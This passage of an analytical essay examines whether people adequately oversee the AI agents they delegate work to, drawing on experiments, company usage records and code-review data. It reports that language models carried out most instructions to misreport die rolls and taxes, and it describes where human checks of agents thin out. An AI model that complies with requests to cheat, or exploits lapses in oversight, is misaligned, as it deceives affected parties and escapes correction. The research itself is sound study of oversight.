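In the first study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had to delegate the reporting to a machine. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to write an explicit rule for each roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 2". The share fell to about 50% when people chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial and the training data let people benefit from a lie without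 spelling it out.

A later study, in which people wrote instructions in ordinary language, is more relevant to AI agents. People asked for some cheating in about a quarter of these instructions, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked human agents to. Typing a request to an agent therefore doesn't by itself produce the extreme dishonesty seen with the dial. The risk may be greater with instructions such as "get our costs down", which set a goal and leave the method to the agent. Someone who prefers not to know how the agent met such a goal also has a reason not to check.

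Delegating to a machine can also remove the check that human workers provide when they refuse to cheat. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully in the die-roll task and a similar experiment about paying tax, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of such instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax experiment. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions sharply reduced the models' compliance. These models are now old, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The experiments also involved tiny amounts of money, and people might behave more honestly where they could lose a job or face prosecution.

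### Changing the price of help

The most direct way to test whether cheaper delegation leads people to delegate more than they can oversee is to change the price or effort of delegating, then measure what people delegate and how well they check it. No published experiment appears to do all of this, but two come close to testing the first part.

In another study by Köbis and colleagues, 801 people could choose whether to delegate their die-roll reports to a machine. About half delegated regardless of the method they had, although the researchers had expected more people to delegate with the dial or the training data than when they had to write explicit rules. The easier methods did change what people asked the machine to do. Reporting ten die rolls takes little effort, however, so delegating it could not save much.

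The other experiment varied the price of AI help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. During a 20-minute session, some could press a button to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. Each correct solution earned a point, worth 15 cents. Each request for help cost 0.18 points for 39 people and 0.1 points for 43 others, while another 42 had no access to it.

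People in the cheaper group made an average of 6.67 requests, twice the 3.33 in the more expensive group. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of about 1.2, close to the estimate for language models on OpenRouter. But requests varied so much between people that the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about one fewer request in the cheaper group to eight more. Wu and colleagues call the difference significant based on a one-sided test at the 10% level, which is a lenient standard.

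The help was always correct, so the experiment could not measure whether people checked it. In a later session without help, the group that had received cheaper help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 seconds for the group that had received more expensive help, with about the same accuracy. Cheaper help may therefore have left people slower at work they would need to understand to check it, though the experiment lasted only about an hour.

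Researchers could run a full test by giving all participants the same agent and the same list of tasks, with a stated penalty for each serious error, ranging from a few cents to several dollars. Participants could do each task themselves or delegate it. Delegating a task would take ten minutes for a randomly chosen half of them and one minute for the rest. The researchers would tell everyone how often the agent makes mistakes, plant errors at that rate, and record which tasks people delegated and which errors they caught. They could also then compare how much people check with how much they should, as Moray wanted.

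The researchers could have the agent do a few of the same tasks for every participant and compare how many errors each group caught in them. Comparing overall catch rates would not be enough, because people who can delegate easily might hand over different tasks and miss more errors only because those tasks are harder to check. Any difference on the shared tasks would be evidence against Huang and colleagues' basic model.

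The experiment would need many people because each person should encounter very few planted errors. Frequent errors would keep participants unusually alert, as the research on rare targets shows. With one planted error per person, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%. The studies of agent supervision had far fewer people, 12 or 36, but Anthropic's experiment had 1,053 testers, more than this experiment would need in total.

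## Usage records: what people hand over and how they supervise it

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors and count how many the participants catch, but the sessions are short and participants have little reason to care about the work. Companies that sell AI agents have records of millions of real sessions, though nobody knows which ones contain errors. These records make it fairly clear that people are handing over more tasks and larger ones, but it is much harder to tell from them whether anyone checks the results.

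### Larger and more valuable tasks

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a language model read the transcripts and assigned each session to one of nine kinds of work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, including deploying, configuring and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. The labels seem fairly reliable, since automatic records show that code changed in more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code.

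The tasks also became more valuable. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using job postings to calibrate the estimates. The average rose by 27% overall, 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. These estimates are coarse, and a freelance price measures labour rather than stakes. The growth in operating software is better evidence that the stakes rose, because deploying or configuring software can affect people who already use it.

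The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt set off about ten actions. This division of labour looks sensible, though an agent carrying out a good plan can still do a lot of damage, for example by deleting the wrong folder.

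The model also rated how much each user knew about the task. An accountant who has never programmed but knows which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, after adjustments for the kind of work, its value and several other differences. The rates are low partly because many successful sessions leave no such evidence. By a looser standard, novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions and the others in 91–92%.

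Experts also delegated more at a time. Their prompts each set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. If the people who hand over the most per prompt are also the best at judging the result, growing delegation is less worrying. However, most of the gap in actions disappears when Anthropic compares similar sessions. Each step up the five-point expertise scale then comes with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert.

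The link between expertise and verified success also comes partly from how the two were defined. Expertise was rated partly on what the user asked Claude to verify, so someone who asks for tests will tend to get a higher rating, and her transcript is also more likely to contain passing tests. Those tests may not cover the error that matters, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where participants left most of the hidden errors in place.

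OpenAI's records also suggest that people are delegating larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, whose weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The study used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample from individual accounts. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share with at least one request estimated at more than an hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

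Some of this growth could come from heavier use, because people who make more requests are more likely to make at least one large one. But if all users behaved alike and the mix of tasks had stayed the same, they would have needed to make about 14 times as many requests to produce the increase in eight-hour tasks. Larger tasks are a more likely explanation.

### Where delegating is easiest

OpenAI's employees can use AI without limits, receive training, and share their workflows with each other. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these employees show how people elsewhere may use AI once there are few barriers to using it.

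| | Individual accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of all output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran agents in parallel during a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

During one week in June 2026, 28.6% of the OpenAI employees who used Codex ran five or more agents at once at some point. The median employee's agents worked a combined 2.5 hours a day, while at the 99th percentile they worked about 71 hours a day. At that level, an employee who spent a ten-hour day only supervising would have about eight minutes for each hour of agent work.

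The comparison fits the claim that people delegate more when delegating is easier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ease. OpenAI's staff know more about AI than most people, and their employer wants them to use its product. The Next Web points out that the study has no data on whether the quality of work improved, and that checking could take up the time agents save. The published figures don't cover how employees reviewed their agents' work.

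### Beyond programming

People still use agents mainly for software work. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that other companies' agents took using Claude, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* based its headline on this result.

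Codex use in other fields has grown quickly since then. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), between February and the summer the number of people using Codex each week at the company's business customers grew 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, and fivefold in engineering. Legal use started from almost nothing, and in June Codex still produced only 1.9% of the AI output of the average legal worker in the organisations that Johnston and colleagues studied. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users are non-developers who use it for work.

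This growth matters for oversight because work other than coding is often harder to check. A developer can run a program to see if it works, but confirming that a contract contains no damaging clause may take a lawyer as long as writing it. People are also moving into work they know less about. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's non-technical staff regularly use Codex for programming, debugging and automation. They may not know enough to review the results.

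Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared sessions that began with nearly identical requests to two products from the AI search company Perplexity, its Search tool and its agent, Computer. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. Yang and colleagues also found that people gave Computer broader tasks, which more often spanned more than one occupation and combined several connected jobs. These tasks included kinds of work that were almost absent from the same people's searches.

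Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), the abstract of a talk about this research, explains the difference in terms of effort. Agents take more effort to set up than a search, but less for each further step. If an agent needs 10 minutes of setup and 1 minute per step, and a person using a search tool spends 3 minutes per step, the agent saves time on any task with more than five steps. If this explanation is right, people will mostly give agents long tasks, which also tend to take longer to check. But Computer and Search also differ in what they can do, so the data can't show how much of the change is due to effort.

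Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. A model rated each session from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided for itself. Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than sessions in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its other agent. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated the same kinds of task more fully in Claude Code. The median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of discussion in chat and Cowork, but a single user prompt in Claude Code. Among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

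A product's design may therefore affect how much people hand over, even when the underlying model is similar. However, people who already prefer to delegate may choose Claude Code. A single prompt also doesn't imply poor oversight, since the person who wrote it may read the finished post closely.

The same report has some evidence that people stay involved when the work is more valuable. In chat and Cowork, conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many rounds as those from the worst-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each round. Some of the extra rounds may have been requests for more work rather than checks.

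Ordinary chatbot use has not moved steadily towards delegation. A 2025 edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* found that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* describes a shift back by November 2025, when people collaborated with Claude in 52% of conversations and left the task largely to it in 45%. Some people who wanted to delegate may have moved to agents. Microsoft (2026) found that 49% of more than 100,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant supported cognitive work such as analysis and problem-solving, but this figure doesn't separate people who wanted advice from people who handed over the job.

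### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's February study also tried to measure stakes directly. Claude examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It judged that 73% of all the actions had some form of human involvement and that 80% had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

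These figures are less reassuring than they look because they count actions rather than tasks. An agent may read 50 files before it sends one email, and the email is what matters. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 40 actions would have a 27% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of task, so the share of tasks affected would be lower. A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody notices that it needs reversing. If an agent gives the wrong people access to medical records, the setting takes seconds to correct, but anyone who has already read the records still knows what they contain.

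The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. At least 27% of the actions seem to have had no human involved, although companies may review their agents' work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The data also seem to overstate the risk, because many of the riskiest actions appeared to be security tests in which no real harm was possible.

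Human involvement was lower for more complex work. Claude detected it in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of actions in the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, but neither means that errors in complex work are easier to catch.

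### Approvals, interruptions and plans

Anthropic can see more of what happens in Claude Code because it can follow whole sessions. It measured the length of each turn, meaning how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, so newcomers with smaller tasks may have brought the figure down. People may also have returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

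More experienced users approved fewer actions individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

These figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and few users ever reach 750 sessions. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the figures must have averaged about five a day. Such people may have been unusually willing to delegate from the start. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default at the time, so some of the change could come from people learning where to find the setting that turns this off.

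Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told Claude to stop asking about a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). In June, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of those who had written a rule had made their rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

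A 97% approval rate could reflect careful review if 97% of the requested commands were safe and useful. But in Anthropic's own test, most paid testers also approved a clearly dangerous command, which makes that explanation less likely.

### Is oversight disappearing or moving?

On a pessimistic reading, people are giving up oversight because they tire of approval prompts, first approving by reflex and then switching the prompts off.

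Anthropic takes the more optimistic view that experienced users have only changed how they supervise. The high rejection rate for plans supports this, as does the finding that people make most planning decisions. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' terms, users would be replacing approval of each action with co-planning and real-time monitoring.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. The published averages don't show whether the people who auto-approve are also the ones who interrupt. Suppose experienced users run 40% of their turns with auto-approve and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15% of the others. The average would still be 9%. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. Across all users, 32% of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.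 If experienced users have similar reasons, they interrupt to add context or correct Claude in only about 3% of turns.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the AI companies, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent wrote practically all the code as when they wrote some or all of it themselves. This supports the view that people who approve few actions can still supervise the work.

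Other results from the same logs are less encouraging. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% eight months later, but the interruption rate did not rise. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted it, whereas Anthropic had found that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the agents' autonomy is growing faster than oversight.

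They also ran a security scanner on the code. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote almost everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of the code. People evidently corrected these agents often but left the vulnerabilities in. They may use agents more freely on projects where security matters less, which could explain part of the difference. Scanners also raise false alarms and miss some real problems.

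Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) examined more directly whether people who approve actions less carefully make up for it elsewhere. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Even careful code review can't reveal that the agent read a file of passwords or deleted a database while writing the code.

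Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not report using more safeguards, and they tended to approve actions less carefully. Developers also didn't seem to adjust much to the stakes. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave, while differences between activities, such as planning, testing and security work, explained about 2%. For most kinds of action, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others did. The data are self-reported, and the developers were recruited mainly through social media and a paid survey site, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

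The survey also suggests what people watch for. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. That figure could be lower because such commands are rare, but the pattern is consistent with the other records.

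The evidence suggests that people have shifted some of their oversight away from the agent's individual actions and dropped some of it altogether. They still pay attention to what the agent is trying to do, and they object when the result is visibly wrong. But they pay much less attention to the actions in between, and there is little sign that they have found another way to check them.

### Do people delegate less than they could?

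Anthropic argues that people give models less autonomy than they could handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang", partly by comparing usage with test results. METR, which tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. The longest turns also grew steadily, without jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that people's trust and habits had limited their length. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

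The comparison with METR's estimate mixes two kinds of time, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR measures how long a task would take a person, but an agent might finish a five-hour task in half an hour. OpenAI's Codex data also use human time, and they show that by May 2026 a quarter of individual users had delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. Users therefore don't seem very reluctant to delegate long tasks, although most of their requests were smaller.

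Turn length does not always grow steadily. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examined the Claude Code records of a software company's clients in spring 2026. It found that the longest turns rose above 150 minutes soon after users got a new model, Opus 4.7, and later settled near 90. Long turns are also an unreliable sign of autonomy. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated process to finish.

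A more serious weakness is that a model's ability to complete a task does not show whether anyone would notice when it fails. At a 50% success rate, a developer who delegates ten five-hour tasks can expect five to fail. If she catches 39% of the failures, the share of hidden errors that participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, she will accept about eight results, about three of them wrong. A more capable model would fail less often, but she still wouldn't know which results were wrong.

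The figures from Anthropic's staff don't settle this either, because Claude also judged whether their sessions succeeded. A session with an error that neither the employee nor Claude noticed would count as a success, and an employee who had stopped looking for errors would intervene less. The fall in interventions could therefore mean that the agent improved, that supervision weakened, or both.

Some of the overhang may therefore be sensible caution, because people who only give agents tasks whose results they can check will delegate less than the agents can complete. The effort of checking limits how much these people delegate. Encouraging them to trust the agent more would increase delegation without making errors easier to find.

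### What the records leave out

Almost all of these studies use a model to classify sessions, often one from the same company as the model that did the work. Researchers can check the labels against automatic records or a sample they read themselves, but this is easier for simple facts, such as whether code changed, than for judgments about success, autonomy or risk. Some measures are also misleading because of how they are defined. Jellyfish Research defines supervision as the share of time in which a person is active, and reports low supervision in 9% of ordinary turns but 83% of the longest ones. Five minutes of attention is 50% of a 10-minute turn but 5% of a 100-minute one, so this measure falls as turns get longer even if people spend just as much time supervising.

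The users also keep changing. If newcomers with small tasks arrive quickly enough, average delegation can stay flat while every existing user hands over more. Tracking the same people over time would avoid this problem, but most published figures describe whoever was using the product in a given month.

Coverage is also uneven. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* leaves out sessions that run without a person present. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and they presumably receive the least supervision while they run. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, notes that research on usage has focused on American platforms. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examines the agent configurations that people publish on GitHub. A configuration is good evidence that someone intended to delegate a kind of work regularly, but it doesn't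 record how often the agent did the work or who checked it.

Most importantly, the session records usually end when the agent finishes. A developer may let an agent run for an hour without interruption and then spend the afternoon reading its code, or a colleague may review it the next day. A lawyer may review a contract that an agent drafted. These later checks wouldn't appear in the figures on approvals and interruptions, so the figures can't show what share of delegated work eventually gets an effective check.

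None of these records isolates the effect of making delegation easier either, because models improved, products changed and employers encouraged people to use agents in the same months. A change Anthropic made on 14 August 2026 allows a better comparison. New Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began to run in auto mode by default, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Researchers with access to the records could compare how the size and stakes of delegated tasks changed in the two groups, using the same models in the same weeks. This would show what happens when people no longer have to answer prompts, but not what happens when nobody checks, because a classifier took over the checking on the same day.

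## Output and reviewing capacity in software teams, preprint servers and courts

Usage records miss the checking that happens later, often by someone other than the person who delegated the work. Records of merged code, submitted papers and court filings cover some of this checking.

Anthropic has published one of the steepest increases in output. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. It calls the latent demand for merging code "practically infinite" and says that removing each bottleneck immediately leads to more code.

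At ten minutes per change, reviewing May's output would take 52 people working eight hours a day, and reviewing September's would take 625. If Anthropic had kept to 52 reviewers working those hours, they would have had 50 seconds for each change in September. Few people can review well for eight hours a day. If each engineer reviewed for two hours a day, September's changes would take 2,500 engineers at ten minutes per change.

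The September figure may be a one-day record rather than an average. The chart in Anthropic's article, reproduced in the blog post *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. At 17,000 changes a day, the ten-minute reviews would need 354 people. Between May and July, Anthropic also moved from pull requests to change requests in Antique, a new in-house review tool. If staff or agents began splitting their work into smaller changes, the number of changes grew faster than the amount of code.

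### How Anthropic reorganised review

Anthropic's article describes the system that stores its code but omits how many of the changes a person read. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) quotes the company as saying it could easily write another whole post about Antique.

More is known about the team that builds Claude Code, which keeps its code separate from the rest of the company's. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang and two colleagues, 2026) describes the team's process for checking a change. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without having seen the first one's work. Once the pull request is open, a group of agents looks for bugs, other agents vote on whether each bug is real, and a separate pass looks for security problems. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person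 or nobody, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Staff use new features before the public does, and the team can switch them off quickly.

The team now wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. As recently as March 2026, when Anthropic released its AI reviewer, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* stated that approving changes was "still a human call".

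From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it later reverted (undid) fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverted changes would still have risen by 20%. Reverts are also a rough measure of errors. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) excludes them from its main outcomes because developers also revert changes when they redesign software. Revert counts also leave out errors that a team fixes with a second change and errors that nobody has noticed.

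Wang and colleagues note that code review is also meant to spread understanding of the code across the team. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team also claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the software. Few people ever had a complete model of any large program. But if at most one person is involved in each change, fewer colleagues will know enough to judge the next one.

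### Queues and leaks

When more work arrives than reviewers can handle, either some of it waits or it gets less review. Suppose a team has 1,000 minutes a day for reviewing, enough for 100 changes at ten minutes each, and agents start producing 125 changes a day. If reviewers keep to ten minutes, the queue grows by 25 changes a day, and after 20 working days a new change waits five days. If they cut each review to eight minutes, no queue forms, but more errors may get through.

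When output exceeds reviewing capacity, work may wait in a queue until someone reviews it, or it may leak through, so that accepted work keeps growing while the share reviewed falls. Long waits and flat finished output suggest a queue. Unreviewed merges, approvals without comments and more defects after release suggest a leak, though each has other possible causes. Delivery records from companies mostly show queues, public code repositories show more signs of leaks, and some datasets contain both.

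### Where review holds work back

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two Harvard researchers, have some of the best evidence of a queue. They compared 718 firms that adopted coding agents at different times, using about 300 million records of work from January 2021 to March 2026. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports these changes after adoption:

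| | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Average review time per pull request | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests where a reviewer requested changes | from 13% to about 25% |
| Issues resolved | no significant change |

Suppose a firm opened 100 pull requests a month before adopting AI, and reviewers sent 13 back for changes and accepted the other 87 as they were. After adoption, it opens 123, and reviewers send back about 31 and accept about 92. By this rough calculation, 23% more pull requests yields only about 6% more that need no changes, which fits the finding that firms resolved few or no extra issues.

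Reviewers at these firms seem to have checked more, and the share of workers who review rose by 14%. Because pull requests did not get bigger, Pipeline Mag concludes that agents' drafts need more repair. Stricter rules could also explain the extra reviewing. A junior engineer told the researchers that AI-generated code now needed senior approval, after such code had caused outages. On that engineer's project, one senior colleague handled all approvals and got to the junior's work about once a week. Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, wrote of an earlier version of the paper that code quality did not seem to be suffering. Drafts could need more repair without code quality suffering if reviewers caught the extra problems before merging.

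In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that gains shrank at later stages of the work, in a study of more than 500,000 developers on GitHub. Autonomous agents raised commits (saved changes) by 240%, but projects by 80% and releases by only 30%. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that firms cannot easily replace the human part of the work with more AI. Human effort is like the ore in Jevons's iron industry, which furnaces needed no matter how little coal they burned.

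Review is only one part of that human effort. Someone also has to decide what to build and whether it is ready to release, and people have to want the finished software. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four marketplaces but no increase in total use, and faster review would not fix a shortage of users.

Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed in the United States and Europe named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Of the respondents, 38% said review had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering managers, ran the survey with sponsorship from CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. CodeRabbit benefits from the finding that review is a bottleneck, but the finding that review has slowed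 agrees with Chen and Stratton's data.

### Where work passes with less review

Respondents to the same survey also described weak checks. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. Another question asked how well reviewers understand what they approve: 58% said reviewers grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Similarly, most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment checked something but missed the hidden error. Few organisations would notice the consequences, since only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach users.

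Two other sources suggest that code can wait longer for review while more of it gets through with little or no scrutiny. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports data from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, on 22,000 developers whose teams moved from low to high use of AI. The median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges and not their share, the share of merges that were reviewed fell only if total merges grew by less than 31.3%. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) describes a study in which reviewers saw more AI-written pull requests and approved a larger share of them (36.8%, up from 30.1%). They wrote 22% fewer comments on the code, and pull requests waited more than three times as long. Reviewers under pressure may therefore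 take longer to get to work and still read it less closely.

Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) makes a longer comparison, covering 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories. In 2026, 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same repositories, that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022, after staying flat between 2019 and 2022. The typical pull request grew from 85 changed lines to 124, and the busiest reviewers handled 47% more code. However, a reviewer may read the code carefully and approve it without comment. Reviewsaur also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on what they approve. The report's starkest finding is that 509 approvals arrived faster than anyone could have read the code, but this is a small number compared with the total number of pull requests.

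Studies of public projects on GitHub can compare agents' pull requests with people's. The first two rows of this table come from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) and the last two from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026).

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with no human review (average project) | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| No review comments | 50.2% | 37.9% |
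| Only AI reviewed it (share of those with a review) | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Only people reviewed it (share of those with a review) | 8.1% | 25.2% |

The four-point gap in the first row is modest. Many public projects merge a lot of work without recorded review, whoever wrote it, so agents are only part of the problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found that the no-review rate fell over the period it studied. But if agents increase the number of pull requests, more code will go unreviewed even at a constant rate.

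Records can overstate how much human review took place. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people, so some of what counts as review is more delegation. It is also unclear whether a developer who approves her own agent's code is an independent reviewer. She is if the agent counts as the author, but if it is only her tool, she is approving her own work. Records can also miss review, because a maintainer may read a change without commenting. In the case study *Who Approved This?* (2026), researchers asked the two engineers at a fintech startup directly whether they read every changed line.

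Agents' pull requests also tend to merge faster than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found this in every quarter of the projects' development, with almost no difference in the size of the changes. The reason could be shallower review, easier tasks or developers checking the code before opening the pull request. Review time also varies by tool. In mid-2025, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex took about a tenth of the usual review time, while accepted ones from GitHub's Copilot took 17.2 hours, compared with 3.9 for people's.

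Overloaded reviewers can also throw work away. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research in which reviewers had simply abandoned many of the agents' rejected pull requests, and larger changes were less likely to be merged. Discarding unread work protects the software but also loses whatever was good in that work.

### Stakes, risk and later defects

Errors that get past review matter most in consequential changes, and there is some evidence that reviewers look harder at these. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that projects merged 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests and 79.2% of human ones. That gap of 17.7 percentage points compares with 6.2 for other kinds of change. Reviewers also took longer over agents' security changes. This supports the optimistic view that people concentrate their checking where errors would do the most harm, although agents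 may simply be worse at security work.

Some companies concentrate human review that way as a matter of policy. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an agent that approves pull requests it rates as low-risk and leaves high-risk ones for a person to review. Intercom approves more than 19% of its pull requests without a human reviewer, according to Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*. By the definition of coverage used here, this creates a gap only if the automated checks cannot catch serious errors or the risk ratings are wrong. People also find risk hard to rate. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

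Defects found after merging would be the most direct sign that harmful errors are getting past review, but the evidence on them is mostly poor. In the Faros data, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* notes that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked the use of AI to faster delivery and less stability. CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many problems in 320 AI-assisted pull requests as in 150 human ones, but it counted problems in the code submitted for review, some of which reviewers may have fixed. None of these comparisons controls for how much review the code received. Faros and CodeRabbit also sell products for teams with this problem.

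Merge records are no substitute for such data. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was little indication of the quality of the code that followed.

### When a stranger has to check

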